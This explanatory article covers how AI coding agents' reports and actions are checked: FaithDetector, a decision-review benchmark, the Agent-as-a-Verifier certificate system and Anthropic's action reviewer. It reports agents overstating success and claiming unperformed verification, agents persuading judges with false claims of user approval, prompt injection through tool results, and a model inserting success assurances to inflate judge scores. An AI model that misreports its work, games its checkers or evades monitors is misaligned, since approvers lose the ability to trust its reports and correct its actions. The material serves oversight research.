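The checker could find the gap in the log search without any information about Dublin, because the search is limited to one region and the claim isn't. But it would pass the claim about the ticket, because the owner reopened the ticket after the trace ended, and the checker would need a live query to catch that.

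### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37% of agents' work reports, built a checker called FaithDetector. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the trace leading up to it, and tells the model to look for the kinds of error the researchers had found in other reports, such as overstated success and misattributed evidence. The model lists the claims and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. The researchers withheld everything that happened after the report so that a user's complaint couldn't reveal an error to the model.

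For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They ran both methods on 419 reports from ordinary coding sessions and scored them on 2,356 claims that people had labelled. FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain request.

F1 combines precision (here, the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims flagged):

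F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector's precision was 90.93% and its recall 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, which prevents a checker from scoring well by approving everything. A checker that did so would be right 79% of the time, because that share of the claims was faithful, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%. The 88.91% matters more to approvers, because their problem is the unfaithful claims.

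### A day with 100 reports

The published scores imply how many claims each method caught and missed. For an approver who receives 100 reports like these in a day, containing about 576 claims, the results would be roughly:

| | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 71 | 103 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 48 | 15 |
| Faithful claims flagged | 19 | 10 |
| Total flags to review | 90 | 113 |

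At three minutes each, checking all 576 claims would take 29 hours. Checking the 113 that FaithDetector flags would take under six hours, or under two if the attached excerpts cut the time to a minute each.

Some of the false alarms arose because FaithDetector applied a stricter standard of evidence than the researchers did. For example, the researchers accepted one agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never looked for the file. An approver who was about to delete the only other copy might prefer the stricter standard.

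The unfaithful claims that FaithDetector misses matter more. About 3.3% of the claims it passes are unfaithful, compared with about 20% of all claims before screening. Suppose again that a check costs $3 and reveals 80% of unfaithful claims. Checking a flagged claim is then worthwhile if an unfaithful one costs more than about $4 on average. For a claim that passed, the threshold rises to about $113. Few claims about routine edits would cost that much if unfaithful, but each claim used to justify a permanent deletion may.

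A larger share of the checker's flags would be false if agents made fewer unfaithful claims. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and the checker's error rates stayed the same, 100 reports would produce about 10 correct flags and 13 false ones. Approvers who find that most flags are false may stop reading them.

The evaluation left out claims the researchers couldn't resolve from the logs, so it doesn't show whether FaithDetector handles missing evidence sensibly. FaithDetector's recall also covers only the claims the researchers extracted and labelled, and they warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

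### Picking the decision a user should confirm

A list of false claims may not tell a user which of the agent's decisions matters most. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could identify that decision. They took 100 coding sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions, and cut each off just before the objection. A model then had to name the one decision that most needed the user's confirmation and cite one or two pieces of evidence, each a paragraph the agent had written or a tool call with its result. In one session, the correct answer was a clean-up step that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

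The researchers also built software that reorganises the trace without using AI. It groups the steps by task and puts each of the user's requests beside the actions and replies that followed. All eight models did better at finding evidence with this version. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 56% of sessions, up from 51% with the original trace. AI judges scored how well the decisions the models named matched the reference answers, and the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1. The models ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so they can probably do better.

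The researchers traced the failures of three models, which missed or misdescribed more than half of the decisions. In every case the model had received the relevant evidence, so finding the records was not the main difficulty. An engineer could likewise have the restore-test record for archive-01 and still overlook or misread what it shows.

Every one of those 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising, so the researchers ran a separate test of false alarms, with 50 sessions that contained one and 50 that didn't. They gave the models the reorganised trace:

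| Model | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, which does little to help someone decide where to look. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would flag about 5 of those 10, along with 14 of the other 90.

Another part of the benchmark shows why passing tests can't replace this kind of review. The researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 code repositories without causing any existing test to fail. Scores for explaining the changes with the software's help ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1.

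Finally, the researchers built the method into OpenAI's Codex, requiring the agent to review its own work at set points, and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one task, four checks of an outside service passed only because the software reused a stored response. Without the review, Codex reported that it had verified the service, but with the review it found that it had made no live request and told the user that the connection remained unverified. In another task, Codex adopted a model whose score had risen from 86 to 90 out of 120. The review revealed that 8 of the 80 training examples it had added came from the data used for scoring, and Codex kept the original model instead. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, so these cases illustrate what a review can find but not how often it would.

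### Certificates that someone can rerun

Both of these methods read existing records. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that also runs new checks on a copy of what the agent delivered. It divides the work among six AI roles:

1. The first turns the agent's run into claims, before any check has produced a result that could influence the choice.
2. The second lists the conditions that would make each claim true. For the final result, it works from the task description and basic facts about the starting files, without the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard to "the provided tests pass".
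3. The third looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is still false, or the reverse.
4. The last three propose a check for each condition, run it, and review whether the result settles the question.

Ordinary code combines the results by fixed rules. A check that crashes never counts as a pass, and the agent's log alone is never enough to verify the final result. The output is a certificate containing the claims, the checks and the saved evidence, so someone else can repeat the checks.

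The researchers tested the system on 445 traces, five from each of 89 command-line tasks. For each task, the system had to pick an attempt that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the rest all five attempts had passed or all had failed. The system chose correctly on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for an existing method that used the same AI model to score the attempts from their transcripts. Over all 89 tasks, the system scored 80 and the existing method 74, where a perfect choice would have scored 86. The existing method's best published result, with a different model, is about 78.

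Ties may have helped the new system, because a task counted as correct if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed. A method that sorts attempts into a few verdicts probably produces more ties than one that gives numerical scores.

The system can also send failed checks back to an agent while it works. With this feedback, the same agent solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, but the work took about ten times as long. Certifying a finished command-line attempt took tens of minutes, although an agent produced one in about three minutes. An engineer could wait that long before deleting archive-07, but not before every command.

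In one case, an agent wrote a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector (a direction that the matrix stretches without turning), and the program got full marks on the benchmark. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector, because rounding had erased a small but important difference. The certificate includes that matrix, so an approver or anyone else can run the program on it and see the failure without trusting the AI that found it.

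### A reviewer that never sees the agent's case

Anthropic, by contrast, withholds the agent's claims from its automatic reviewer. It removes the agent's messages, descriptions of commands and tool results, so the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the tool calls themselves. For archive-07, the reviewer would receive an instruction to cut storage costs and the command `delete-volume archive-07`, but none of the three citations.

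Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user has already approved an action. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) supports this concern, finding that AI judges approved more failed tasks when researchers rewrote only the agent's reasoning. Anthropic also removes tool results, because web pages and files can contain instructions that an attacker planted, and the reviewer might follow them if it read them.

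In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. It let the fewest dangerous actions through when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The reviewer loses the ability to check where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. The reviewer may well block the deletion of archive-07, since the user never named the volume and deletion can be permanent. But it would do the same if all three citations were sound, so the engineer would learn nothing about the evidence from the block.

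The reviewer first runs a quick filter that blocks anything suspicious, then a slower stage that reconsiders what the filter has blocked. In March 2026, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The reviewer later caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the trial with paid testers.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Removing the agent's arguments doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because the misleading evidence comes from the user's words.

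Some of the lost context can come from a more reliable source than the agent. By August, Anthropic was showing the reviewer whether a code repository was public before the agent sent anything there, and which unsaved changes a command might destroy. These additions came partly from work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that had tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. After the changes, the reviewer missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%. Software could likewise show the reviewer the live status of the archive-07 ticket without passing on the agent's description of the ticket.

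### Trusting the checker

One objection to all of these systems is that a checker is another AI, so the approver has only exchanged one unverified statement for another. The objection is strongest if the checker and the agent make the same mistakes. FaithDetector misses 13% of unfaithful claims, or 15 per 100 reports. A second checker with the same recall would reduce that to about 2 if its errors were independent of the first's, but would catch none of the 15 if it missed the same claims.

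Agent-as-a-Verifier provides some evidence that models from the same family make the same mistakes. When it replaced the model behind every role with a stronger one from the same family, the new model corrected some errors but repeated others. Both models approved a failed database repair because they compared the result with the agent's own repaired copy. Both also rejected a correct program for using a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed. The researchers chose these tasks because the first model had made mistakes on them, so the results don't show how common shared errors are. Shared errors were probably less of a problem in FaithDetector's test, because FaithDetector uses an OpenAI model and most of the sessions came from users of Anthropic's Claude Code. A company that has a model check its own reports may get worse results than FaithDetector did.

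Yang and colleagues warn that if developers reward agents for satisfying an imperfect detector, the agents may learn to evade it. They cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not.

Approvers may also defer to the checker. Yang and colleagues say its effect on people's decisions is untested, but the display experiments are a reason for concern, because green check marks seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. Deference isn't always a mistake. An approver who reviewed only the claims FaithDetector flagged, and judged those correctly, would catch 87% of unfaithful claims. That is more than people caught in any of the display experiments, although the tasks differed. Deference is more dangerous when the fault is in something the checker doesn't examine.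 If it marks the claim about the archive-07 ticket as supported, the engineer has less reason to open the ticket and see that the owner has reopened it.

The best reply to the objection is that people can check a checker's findings against the record, which they can't do with a bare score. A flag comes with an excerpt or a failed test, so the approver can often confirm it in a minute. A pass is harder to confirm because it also depends on whether the checker looked for the right things. The certificate for the failed database repair shows that the verifier compared the agent's work with itself, but no one will notice unless they read a certificate marked "verified".

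A company can still measure how often the checker wrongly passes claims by having people check a random sample of those it passed. At FaithDetector's error rate, 100 passed claims should contain about three unfaithful ones. Finding ten would be strong evidence that the checker had become less reliable, perhaps because a new agent makes errors that it misses. At three minutes per claim, the sample would take five hours, which a team of approvers could share. They would need to consult the original systems as well as the trace, or they would repeat the checker's mistake with the ticket.
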